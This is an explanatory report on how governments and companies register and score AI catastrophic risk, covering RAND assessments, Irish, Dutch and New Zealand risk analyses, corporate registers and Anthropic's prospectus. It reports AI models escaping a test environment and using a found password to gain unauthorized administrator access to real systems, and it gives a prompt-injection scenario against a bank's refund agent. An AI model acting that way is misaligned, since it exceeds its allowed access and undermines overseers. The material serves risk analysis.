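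The intervals for impacts are uncertain by roughly a factor of two, which is small compared with the differences between the rows. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids wider than about a kilometer that could hit Earth, and none poses a risk for at least a century. The actual chance of a large asteroid impact is therefore lower than the long-run average, though comets are harder to track.

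Better evidence also leads to better plans. An impact with no warning calls for the same response as an earthquake. With a few days' notice, the response would be more like that for a hurricane. With ten years or more, a space agency could try to push the object off course. For AI, the researchers proposed ways to prevent a catastrophe, such as safer design, human oversight and the ability to withdraw a faulty system. They wrote "not applicable" under response and recovery because it was too uncertain how a catastrophe might happen and what would follow.

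Although the law is about emergency planning, it leaves planners at FEMA with guidance on responding to a comet that may not come for millions of years, but not on responding to an AI system that is disrupting hospitals. The British government has at least begun to fund a capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents.

### What has changed since early 2024

The assessment describes AI as it stood in about early 2024. Willis and colleagues called existing AI "narrow", meaning each system worked in a single field such as image classification. Their example of relying too much on AI was a lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. By December 2026, AI models had broken into a hardened test network, and agents had coordinated in ways nobody intended.

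These events provide evidence on whether AI systems could act outside human intentions and whether they could do so with dangerous skills, both of which the 2024 assessment treated as largely hypothetical. They happened in testing or development and do not show that AI could take over the world, but they make the statement that there was no compelling evidence for disempowerment within thirty years much harder to defend than when RAND published it.

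RAND's own work has moved in this direction. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises about the day after artificial general intelligence arrives, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks. The scenario concerned AI's help with viruses. The researchers proposed early-warning systems for disease, monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, and playbooks for officials. The earlier team had considered this kind of response planning inapplicable. In March, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which measures would best reduce the chance of AI catastrophes, including loss of human control.

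A probability is still missing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected personal estimates in September, which still varied widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist and company founder, called any figure a wild guess but considered the danger much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Some of the people quoted mean extinction and others mean loss of control, so two identical figures might refer to different outcomes.

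### Could AI kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examined what an AI would have to do to cause human extinction. The researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it with three scenarios, involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate on a large scale).

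The lead author argues in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction would not be easy. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. Some researchers count a population below 5,000 as extinct, and a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people to reach that level.

Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. According to passages quoted in The Sociable, someone could mass-produce gases with an extreme warming effect and make the planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat", although they could not say how AI would be instrumental in it. Nobody could produce enough gas by accident, so an AI that used this method would need extinction as its goal, and it would also have to hide what it was doing.

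The study is a good reason to doubt that extinction would be quick or easy, but its conclusion covers only extinction. A war or plague that killed half of humanity would not count, though it would reach the highest category for deaths in the 2024 assessment. The researchers also examined the three methods separately and accepted that a capable adversary might combine them. If a few experts can't think of a complete plan for killing everyone, that is only modest evidence that a more capable system couldn't.

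### A risk register for infrastructure

In March 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave officials 240 days to develop a National Risk Register. The register was to identify and quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, related systems and their users, and be revised at least every four years. The British government describes its register as a planning tool, but the American one is also supposed to guide intelligence work, private and state investment, and the federal budget, so scoring a risk too low could reduce the money as well as the attention devoted to it.

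The register was due by 13 November 2025, but no public edition seems to have appeared. Officials may have completed it on time without publishing it. The order required them to publish a separate resilience strategy, but only to "coordinate the development" of the register.

The order never mentions AI, so it is also unclear whether the register covers it. The order lists cyber attacks as an example of a risk, so an attack that used AI would fit easily. An AI agent that accidentally shut down part of the power grid would be harder to classify, because the event would be neither natural nor malign. Officials could still include it, but they would have no particular reason to under the order's wording.

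### The June 2026 order on advanced AI

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), a later order dated 2 June, deals with AI directly, but it requires officials to test models rather than assess risks to the country. It gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order prohibits using this system to create a compulsory license.

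This is a capability threshold, but the safeguards that follow are voluntary. The tests measure what a model can do to a computer system, not how likely anyone is to use it that way or how much harm would follow. The order requires no tests for biological weapons or loss of control. Officials can test each new model when it arrives, while the catastrophic risk assessment is done only once a decade. They could use the results to update the cyber entries in the infrastructure register, but the order does not require this.

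### The missing response plans

The assessment was the first duty under the 2022 act. *Title 6* also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to add an annex to each federal interagency emergency plan. The annex must include a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe in the United States. Planners must assume that several levels of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the military cannot help much.

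These assumptions would apply to an AI-assisted attack on the power grid as well as to a nuclear war. The annex could therefore be useful for AI-related disasters even if nobody agreed on how likely they are, which is probably the best argument for treating catastrophic risk as a matter for emergency planners.

FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of the annex's completion, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the act sets no deadline for the annex, so the deadlines for the exercise and the report depend on when officials finish it. There is no public sign that they have written the annex, held the exercise or sent the report. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has ordered a review of the main national preparedness policies and a move away from planning for all hazards together, the approach such an annex would depend on.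 The next full assessment is due in December 2033, nearly ten years after RAND's researchers wrote their chapter on AI.

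## Other countries: standalone entry, driver or omission

Ireland lists AI as a separate national risk. The Dutch intelligence services treat it as a factor that worsens existing threats, and a draft New Zealand briefing on long-term hazards omits AI catastrophes. None of the three governments seems to have published a score for loss of control over AI.

| Document | Method | Looks ahead | Place of AI | Loss of control |
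|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, strategic risks (2024) | unranked list, after public consultation | short to long term | own entry, together with other advanced technologies | no separate entry |
| Netherlands, national risk analysis (2022) | scored scenarios | five years | not a theme or category | not a category |
| Netherlands, AI scenarios (2025) | unscored scenarios | up to five years | main subject | human-level AI out of scope |
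| New Zealand, hazards briefing (2025 draft) | policy discussion | long term | some benefits for managing risk | missing, according to critics |

### Ireland's two assessments

Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment, and AI has its own entry in the one that doesn't score risks. That document, the Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024), lists 24 strategic risks. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is one of five technological risks, along with energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

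Ireland's Department of the Taoiseach (prime minister) drafts the list with other departments and then asks the public what is missing. The government introduced this process after the financial crisis of 2008–09, and the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* describes it as a safeguard against groupthink. AI can get onto such a list fairly easily because nobody has to agree on a probability first.

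Officials can list AI as a risk without having loss of control in mind. In the previous edition, from 2023, Irish officials warned about threats to jobs and about disinformation and deepfakes that could distort markets, weaken social cohesion or cause political instability, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI poses significant threat to Irish jobs, says report*. These concerns are much the same as those in Britain's analysis of chronic risks.

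The entry also leads to less action than its prominence suggests. According to the OECD, the strategic list does not rank its risks, recommend measures or identify who is responsible for each one. A British cyber entry mentions AI only as a driver, but a department is accountable for it.

The government is supposed to publish the list every year but did not do so in 2025. The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026) reported in March that the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, considered the 2024 edition still valid and expected the next one later in 2026. That edition does not seem to have appeared yet.

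The Department of Defence runs the other assessment, which is closer to the British register. European Union (EU) membership requires Ireland to complete it every three years, according to the public broadcaster RTÉ. Departments submit risks that could cause a national emergency, and expert groups place them on a risk matrix. The latest edition, from March 2024, ranks four risks highest: a pandemic, a cyber attack, infections that resist antimicrobial drugs, and disruption to critical supply chains.

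Britain treats antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk and doesn't score it, while Ireland scores it and puts it near the top. Officials can therefore put slow risks on a matrix if they want to. Antimicrobial resistance is easier to score than loss of control over AI because doctors can count deaths from resistant infections, and nobody has comparable data on loss of control.

### What happens to a risk that nobody can score

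The Irish defense assessment keeps a separate category for emerging risks, which it defines as "not yet ready for full risk assessment" but likely to appear in the medium to long term. The OECD explains that officials usually lack the data to describe such a risk formally, so they flag it and assign a lead department to watch it instead of placing it on the matrix. At each meeting of the government's emergency planning task force, that department reports whether the risk is still maturing, no longer belongs in the category or is ready for a full assessment. If the risk materializes in the meantime, the task force can call in experts and attach their findings to the published assessment.

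A risk matrix needs a likelihood and an impact, so officials who can't estimate both would have to invent numbers or ignore the risk. The main reason for keeping a separate watch list is that it lets them record the risk, name someone to follow it and wait for better evidence.

However, the OECD criticizes the Irish definition for treating "emerging" as if it meant "delayed". Some risks can emerge within days, and officials may miss them if they assume it is too early to assess them. This objection is serious for AI because a new model can have abilities on release that its predecessor lacked, while a lead department reports only when the task force meets.

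The OECD also notes that each group of experts looks for emerging risks only within its own field. An AI agent that shut down hospital computers and part of the power grid would fall under health, energy and cyber security, and each group might expect another to raise it. Departments prepare their submissions in their own ways, without central quality control. One Irish official told the OECD that the center had no "reach inside in the departments" to see who was doing the forecasting, or how well.

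Another official defended the system, saying that officials plan for the reasonable worst case of any scenario they can describe and rely on general plans that suit many emergencies for the rest. The British government defends its own register in much the same way, but general plans are no better suited to stopping a faulty AI system in Ireland than in Britain.

The OECD rates Ireland as "leading" at identifying emerging risks but "nascent" at running exercises for them. A senior official asked, "How do you exercise an emerging risk?" RAND's exercises about the day after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives are one possible answer. The players needed only a situation and a list of people who would have to act, not an estimate of how likely the situation was.

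The study also covers Israel, South Korea and the United States. It found that governments in all four countries have ways to spot new risks but struggle to turn what they find into plans. An American official blamed incentives, saying leaders may not want responsibility for a risk that comes without extra money.

South Korea has a dedicated body for emerging risks, a committee that selects them twice a year, and a system that sorts them by how uncertain they are. Sorting by uncertainty would suit AI well, because AI-assisted fraud and loss of control over AI need different treatment. Israel requires ministries to plan for risks outside their formal mandates, which reduces the chance that a risk will have no owner. The OECD cites Britain's unpublished AI risk register as one of its examples of clear ownership.

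### The Netherlands: scored scenarios without AI

The Netherlands has a more elaborate scoring system. The *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) is a national risk analysis by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of seven organizations that includes the public health institute and both intelligence services. Experts scored more than sixty scenarios against 18 criteria, such as deaths and damage to the international order, using five classes for likelihood and five for impact. As in the British table, the likelihood and impact in a row are independent of each other.

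| Class | Chance within five years | Description of the likelihood | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 0.05% | no concrete signs, not considered imaginable | under 10 | under €50 million |
| B | 0.05–0.5% | no concrete signs, somewhat imaginable | 10–100 | up to €500 million |
| C | 0.5–5% | no concrete signs, but imaginable | 100–1,000 | up to €5 billion |
| D | 5–50% | very imaginable, with some signs | 1,000–10,000 | up to €50 billion |
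| E | over 50% | concrete signs that it could happen | over 10,000 | over €50 billion |

Unlike the British, the Dutch use the same five-year period for attacks and accidents. Depending on the event, experts can choose a likelihood class by percentage or by description. The descriptions let experts score an event that has never happened, but they also make the probability depend on what an expert can imagine. An expert who finds loss of control imaginable but sees no concrete signs of it would choose class C. A colleague who cannot imagine it would choose class A, which has a probability at least ten times lower. Someone who counted this year's incidents with AI agents as signs might choose class D.

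The top impact class starts at 10,000 deaths, ten times the British threshold, although the country has about a quarter of Britain's population. The class has no upper limit, so a worldwide AI catastrophe could score no higher than a flood from the sea or a new pandemic like Covid-19, which the analysts placed among the scenarios with the greatest impact.

For the threats with the greatest impact, the analysts suggest that the government should mainly try to reduce their likelihood, but they also ask how much it can do this on its own. The government has less control over AI models trained abroad than over sea walls.

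The analysis also has two categories without scores. "Slumbering threats" may do little damage now but could become serious over 10 to 20 years, often after a tipping point that makes them very hard to stop. "Wild cards" are conceivable but harder to imagine, and their consequences are very uncertain but would probably be severe. Gradual loss of control over AI would fit the description of a slumbering threat, and sudden loss of control would fit that of a wild card. But AI does not appear among the nine threat themes or the categories under them.

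That was understandable at the time, because the experts scored their scenarios in January and February 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But the Dutch government's international security strategy from June, *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), still describes the 2022 analysis and the national strategy based on it as the framework for the whole government. The experts judged likelihood over five years, a period that ends in early 2027.

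### How the Dutch services came to see AI as an amplifier

Dutch officials have since studied AI separately. In December 2024, the three national security and intelligence bodies, the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, published a joint analysis for the general public, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*. They concluded that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the country. They gave the examples of sabotage, hacking, disinformation, radicalization and theft, which AI can make easier, faster and cheaper.

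The services argued that AI is not a danger in itself and that the threat comes from how people apply it and what they intend. This driver approach fits misuse better than malfunctions, though the services also mentioned unintended side effects. They added that people do not understand how modern language models reach their decisions, and called this a large and possibly dangerous shortcoming.

The Dutch services were much more definite about the largest outcomes, writing that AI will "certainly" not mean the end of humanity. The evidence does not support that certainty, because RAND's researchers could not rule out every route to extinction. The services may have been confident because, by their account, most experts at the time doubted that AGI would ever exist, but those doubts do not show that AGI would be safe if it were built.

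The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, which produced the 2022 assessment, came somewhat closer to the problem of control in its *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), an update on national security trends. The update includes AI among seven technologies and describes a "predictability problem". People cannot always foresee what an AI system will do, because an attacker may have manipulated its data, its reasoning may be impossible to explain, or it may meet a situation unlike anything in its training. The examples are military: a missile defense system that ignores an incoming threat, or a weapon that attacks the wrong target.

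The section on robots adds the concern that people may lose control of autonomous weapons. But the section on AI has no scenario in which a general-purpose system escapes control. It treats unpredictability partly as a problem of trust, since organizations may hesitate to use systems they cannot predict. That concern is reasonable for a defense ministry, but it is nearly the opposite of worrying that people will trust these systems too much.

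A later study, *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025), explores how AI could affect national security over the next five years. The Dutch domestic intelligence service and digital infrastructure authority commissioned it. The researchers interviewed experts, held a workshop and built scenarios around two uncertainties: how much access Europeans have to advanced AI, and how widely people use it.

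In the first scenario, openly available models spread widely and help hackers and terrorists. In the second, AI agents enter every part of life, disrupting the labor market and causing unrest. In the third, Europe relies entirely on American or Chinese AI and loses its digital independence. Like loss of control, this outcome is irreversible, but control passes to foreign powers rather than to machines.

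Gomes and colleagues explicitly left AGI out of scope. They described all recent breakthroughs as "narrow" AI, the term RAND's researchers had used in 2024, and extrapolated from those. They also wrote that AI's path was too uncertain to predict, which made scenarios difficult but indispensable. Given that uncertainty, excluding the possibility that experts argue about most is odd. The intelligence service could include an AGI scenario without believing that AGI is likely. Without one, people or governments remain in charge in all three of its scenarios.

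In 2024 the services reported doubt that AGI would ever exist, but within a year Gomes and colleagues described heavy debate over whether it would emerge soon. The official risk analysis, with its scores and five-year horizon, reflects neither the doubt nor the debate.

### New Zealand's missing catastrophes

New Zealand's draft briefing of August 2025 looks beyond the next few years and argues for preventing disasters instead of paying for recovery. The prime minister's department and the environment ministry presented it for public comment. It covers earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, severe weather and solar storms, and discusses how one disaster can set off another.

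Wilson, Kerr and Boyd, in *New government document on hazards*, praised this approach but objected to the omission of AI catastrophes, nuclear war, eruptions abroad large enough to block sunlight, and the most extreme pandemics. The draft acknowledges that AI can help manage risk, but they think it does not properly address the harm AI could do. They mention cyber attacks, interference with the control of nuclear weapons, and an AI takeover that uses several engineered pandemics at once.

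Wilson and colleagues note that New Zealand's public risk register leaves out nuclear war as well as AI. Governments have worried about nuclear war for some eighty years, so novelty does not explain AI's omission. The missing risks mostly begin abroad and could overwhelm any national response. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, see these omissions as part of a wider focus on familiar, local hazards.

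New Zealand's government, with five million citizens, can reasonably ask what it would do with an AI entry. Wilson and colleagues suggest working with like-minded countries on treaties and strengthening defenses against cyber attacks and misinformation. For an engineered pandemic, they recommend the ability to close the border quickly, which would help whether or not AI had designed the virus. New Zealand could therefore prepare for part of the danger without naming AI. But closing the border would not stop an AI system from reaching the country's power grid through the internet, and planners who never write that scenario have no reason to notice the gap.

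### Shared hazards, different scores

EU countries must all assess their national risks and report to the European Commission, which issues guidance on how to do it. The OECD reports that Ireland revised its defense assessment in 2023 in line with the EU's reporting guidelines, changing its impact criteria, consulting the public more and adding a search for emerging risks. But Ireland did not include the emerging risks in its scoring. The Dutch analysis likewise considers threats 10 to 20 years away but scores only those within the next five.

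National risk assessments differ even for hazards that governments understand much better than AI. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, from CSS, a Swiss center for security studies, compares how nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re assess five hazards: electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. Their estimates of likelihood and impact differ noticeably, although the countries' exposure to these hazards is correlated.

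Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Ash from an Icelandic volcano does more damage in Scotland than in Switzerland, and an electricity shortage abroad is a greater risk to a country that imports its electricity. Governments may also choose a milder or more severe scenario for the same hazard.

Countries also use different scales, so their matrices can differ even when their estimates are the same. Suppose that Britain and the Netherlands both estimated a 30 percent chance of an accident killing 2,000 people within five years. Based on deaths alone, Britain would give it the highest score for both likelihood and impact, while the Netherlands would give it the second-highest for both.

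Comparing AI scores would be harder still, because governments would first have to agree on what to score. Ireland's single entry could cover anything from deepfakes to an AI takeover, while the Netherlands spreads the effects of AI across many other threats. But the chance that a model sold in both countries escapes its developer's control is the same for both, and only the damage would depend on the country. Governments could therefore in principle share one estimate of the likelihood and each judge the impact on their own country.

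## Company risk registers and annual reports

In its risk register, a company scores AI by how much it could harm the company's own objectives. A failure that would bankrupt the company gets the highest impact score, and the score is usually no higher if the failure would also ruin thousands of other people. Most large American companies now name AI as a risk in their annual reports, but they write mainly about reputation, cyber security and the law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further in October 2026 and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

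### From objectives to a residual score

Many companies base their registers on one of two general frameworks. One is ISO 31000, the international standard that describes risk management as a cycle. The other comes from COSO, a committee of five American accounting and finance associations, which revised it in 2017 to connect risk more closely with strategy. The Institute of Risk Management surveyed more than 350 practitioners for *IRM Risk Trends 2026*, and 35 percent of the chief risk officers among them said their organizations relied most on ISO 31000.

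Both frameworks start from the company's objectives. The board decides how much risk to accept in pursuing them, which COSO calls risk appetite. Managers then describe what could go wrong and often score each risk twice, first as if nobody had done anything about it (the inherent score) and then with controls such as spending limits and human checks in place (the residual score). If the residual score exceeds the appetite, the company can add controls, buy insurance or give up the activity. Neither framework prescribes a scoring scale, so each company sets its own.

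Suppose a bank with £2 billion of capital lets an AI agent handle complaints and pay refunds. The bank's objectives are to pay the right people on time and to keep its license. The board scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and wants to approve any risk that scores above 8. The risk manager imagines that a fraudster hides instructions in a document attached to a complaint, and that the agent follows them and sends money to the fraudster's accounts.

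| | Inherent (no controls) | Residual (with controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within a year | 4 (20–50%) | 3 (5–20%) |
| Largest loss | £10 million a day for 10 days: £100 million | £1 million a day for 2 days: £2 million |
| Impact | 4 (£50–250 million) | 2 (£1–10 million) |
| Score | 16 | 6 |

The bank has three controls in this example. A filter catches most hidden instructions, the agent needs a person's approval to pay out more than £1 million a day, and staff check all refunds every two days. The residual score is within the board's risk appetite, so the bank keeps using the agent.

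That score depends on the controls working. In the IRM survey, 35 percent of practitioners named over-reliance on AI as the most significant risk of adopting it, second only to data breaches at 45 percent. If the bank's staff approve every request because the agent is nearly always right, the loss could rise back toward £100 million while the register still shows a 6. The score also depends on the agent being unable to change its own payment limit, which is less certain now that an agent has broken out of an isolated test environment.

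The entry also covers only one bank. If fifty banks bought the same agent, one hidden instruction might work on all of them on the same day. Each bank would have recorded a possible loss of £2 million, but none would have recorded the risk of all fifty suspending payments at once.

### Where the impact scale ends

The bank's owners can lose no more than the capital they have in it, so if a failure does total harm *L* and the bank has capital *C*, they lose at most the smaller of the two, min(*L*, *C*). The table compares two failures, assuming that the bank is liable for all the harm.

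| Failure | Chance in a year | Total harm | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank collapses | 2.5% | £2 billion | £50 million | £50 million |
| The failure spreads through the payment system | 0.1% | £50 billion | £50 million | £2 million |

The two failures are equally bad for society, but the larger one looks only 1/25 as bad to the bank. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A firm that could not pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. The bank would be even less concerned about a worldwide AI catastrophe, since there might be no courts left to make it pay.

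As long as a company would stay solvent, harm to outsiders counts in its risk assessment if it leads to compensation, fines, lost customers or a lost license. In April 2026, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters on a prospectus from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Several agencies were investigating sexually abusive images that xAI's technology had produced, and SpaceX warned that it might lose access to some markets. The prospectus therefore presents the harm to the people in the images as a threat to sales. The prospect of such losses gives a company some reason to prevent harm that regulators can trace to it, but much less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly over many people or has many causes.

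Some companies score harm to people directly. A chemical plant, for example, may have separate impact scales for injuries and pollution. But the top band of the injury scale often starts at a few deaths, so an explosion that kills a few workers would get the same score as a catastrophe that kills millions.

### Frameworks that ask about harm to society

Companies can use two frameworks written for AI to assess harm beyond their own losses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It covers harm to people, organizations and ecosystems, including the global financial system and the environment. Companies that follow it document the likelihood and size of each effect, including effects on society. If a system presents catastrophic risks, NIST advises them to safely stop developing or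 deploying it until they can manage those risks. But the framework is voluntary, and each company decides how much risk is tolerable.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires a company seeking certification to assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. The company must repeat this work at planned intervals and after significant changes. Auditors check that the company has followed the process, but the company decides which consequences are acceptable.

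Suppose the bank's agent wrongly freezes 40,000 accounts on payday and the bank pays each customer £50 in compensation. The bank loses £2 million, an impact of 2. An assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 should also record that 40,000 households could not pay their rent or buy food that day. The bank may then add a control or accept the risk, but either way it will have a record that it considered the harm to customers.

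British financial regulators go further and have, since 2022, required banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption it can suffer before this causes intolerable harm to customers or the financial system. Banks must show they can stay within this limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. They must therefore consider harm to outsiders even if they would lose little themselves. But the rule leaves out the most extreme events, as does the reasonable worst-case scenario in the national register.

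In the IRM survey, 32 percent of practitioners said their organization had no framework for governing AI risks, and only 28 percent reported a formal structure with board oversight. Forty-two percent felt prepared to identify and manage AI risks, while 16 percent felt completely unprepared.

### What large companies disclose

Company risk registers are private, so outsiders rely mostly on annual reports. American listed companies file theirs on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The form's "risk factors" section lists risks without scores or named owners. The figures below cover the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

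| Annual reports | Share naming AI as a material risk |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% |
| 2024 | 58% |
| 2025, filings to mid-August | 72% |
| 2025, data to December | 83% |

The figures come from The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, and its later release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*. The 2024 figure appears in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025). Disclosure has also risen sharply among large European companies, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026).

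Reputation is the most common concern. In the mid-2025 data, 38 percent of companies mentioned it and 20 percent mentioned cyber security, according to BetaNews' *Most big US companies now flag AI use*. Companies also warned of legal and regulatory trouble, which they expect to develop more slowly. According to Vien, they count privacy, made-up answers, competition, and bias as reputational risks. A biased system mainly hurts the people it treats unfairly, but the company reports the damage to its own reputation. Catastrophic harm is not among the leading categories.

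The rise from 12 to 83 percent is weak evidence that companies consider AI more dangerous, because they also use it much more than they did in 2023 and their lawyers have other reasons to mention it. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) describes the drafting of risk factors as "inherently defensive". The SEC has no specific rules on AI disclosure, as The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) notes, so companies have wide discretion over what to write. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a review of 503 filings from 2025, in which 380 companies had added or expanded language on AI risks. The boards that approve these warnings may find them hard to judge, since fewer than 3 percent of S&P 500 directors have disclosed expertise in AI.

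The finance industry has recently begun to treat AI as a risk in its own right. The trade publication Risk.net polls the industry each year on operational risks, which are risks of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. In *Top 10 op risks 2026* (2026), AI entered the ranking in fifth place, after only a handful of respondents had written it in the year before. Cyber risk stayed first. Respondents had previously treated AI as a driver of other risks, especially cyber attacks, supplier failures and transaction errors, so listing it separately gives the ranking the same double-counting problem as government registers.

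### Existential risk in a prospectus

A company selling shares to the American public for the first time must file a prospectus on Form S-1. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026), journalists wondered how an AI developer's lawyers would word the risk of ending civilization. Anthropic's filing appeared on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 cover risk factors, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

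Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose existential risks, particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. It added that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also described these dangers as a risk to its own finances. For example, if AI progressed faster than safety measures, regulators might intervene and the company's reputation might suffer.

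*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not be able to either. This comes close to admitting that the company could not pay for the harm itself. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but that would cover only a small part of any damage too large for the whole insurance industry.

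Securities law helps explain both the warning and its limits. SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. American courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability and the size of its effect on the company. An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effect would be large enough, but only effects on the company count. The rules don't require companies to estimate probabilities, so Anthropic can mention extinction without saying how likely it is. In public remarks, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

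A warning also protects the company, because investors can sue over a false statement or a material omission in a prospectus but will find it harder to claim that the company hid a danger it described in writing. According to the website The State of AI, a risk factor differs from an interview or a speech because the company is legally liable for what it writes. A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as merely possible. This is probably one reason Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cyber security tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access and read someone's personal information.

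Investors who sue over a prospectus can recover at most the offering price of their shares. People who own no shares have no claim under this law, even if an AI model harms them.

Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". In the detailed commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Both can be right, since the warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but milder than Amodei's statements elsewhere. The length of the risk factors section proves little about candor, since Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words for its own, compared with Anthropic's 69,800.

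Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's harms to shareholders but not to everyone else. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" and, in research with the charity Oxfam, has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that identifies who was harmed, including a doctor who lost skills after relying on an algorithm. Such a register would correct the bias toward shareholders, but it is less suited to loss of control because it is built around harms that have already happened.

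Anthropic has an unusual reason to consider such a statement because it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". Under ISO 31000, a catastrophe would therefore threaten one of its objectives, and the company's impact scale need not end at insolvency. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so outsiders depend on the company to take it seriously.

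The other large developers have disclosed less about catastrophic harm, at least in share offerings. SpaceX listed in June, and *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes its disclosures about xAI's Grok chatbot as covering a wide range of legal and regulatory risks. An investor group complained to the SEC that the prospectus did not mention that xAI's co-founders had been leaving, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). OpenAI filed its paperwork confidentially in June, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). No public version seems to have appeared.

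### Should a company register what it cannot influence?

A furniture retailer has good reasons to leave loss of control over AI out of its risk register. Its staff cannot make an AI laboratory train models more safely, so whoever owned the entry would have little to do. If loss of control led to the collapse of civilization, the retailer's sales target would no longer matter, so there would be little use in recording the threat to it. The entry would also take time from risks the staff can reduce, such as warehouse fires. In the IRM survey, 71 percent of chief risk officers said that limited budgets, staff and time were the biggest obstacle to embedding risk management.

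This defense is much weaker for companies that many others depend on. A company that runs a power grid or a water network decides how much access an AI agent gets to its equipment, and it can keep manual controls and train staff to use them. A risk register entry such as "we lose automated control of the pumps for three weeks" would be enough to plan for this, even if the company doesn't know the probability of an AI takeover. The preparations would also help after an ordinary cyber attack.

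Suppliers can also do more harm than their own registers show. CrowdStrike's customers, and the customers of those companies, bore much of the cost of its outage in July 2024. A supplier that puts the same AI agent into thousands of companies could cause a similar failure, but it can limit the damage by releasing updates gradually and keeping a way to switch the agent off. The European Union's NIS2 directive on cyber security requires operators in sectors such as energy, water and health to consider the social and economic impact of incidents, as well as the security of their suppliers.

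AI developers have the most influence, so they can hardly use this defense. For the most dangerous outcomes, they rely mainly on capability thresholds instead of scores. Even the furniture retailer has reason to plan for the possibility that a developer or government has to shut down a widely used model after an incident. If the retailer uses that model to take orders, its register should name someone who knows how to take them without it.

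## AI developers: thresholds in place of scores

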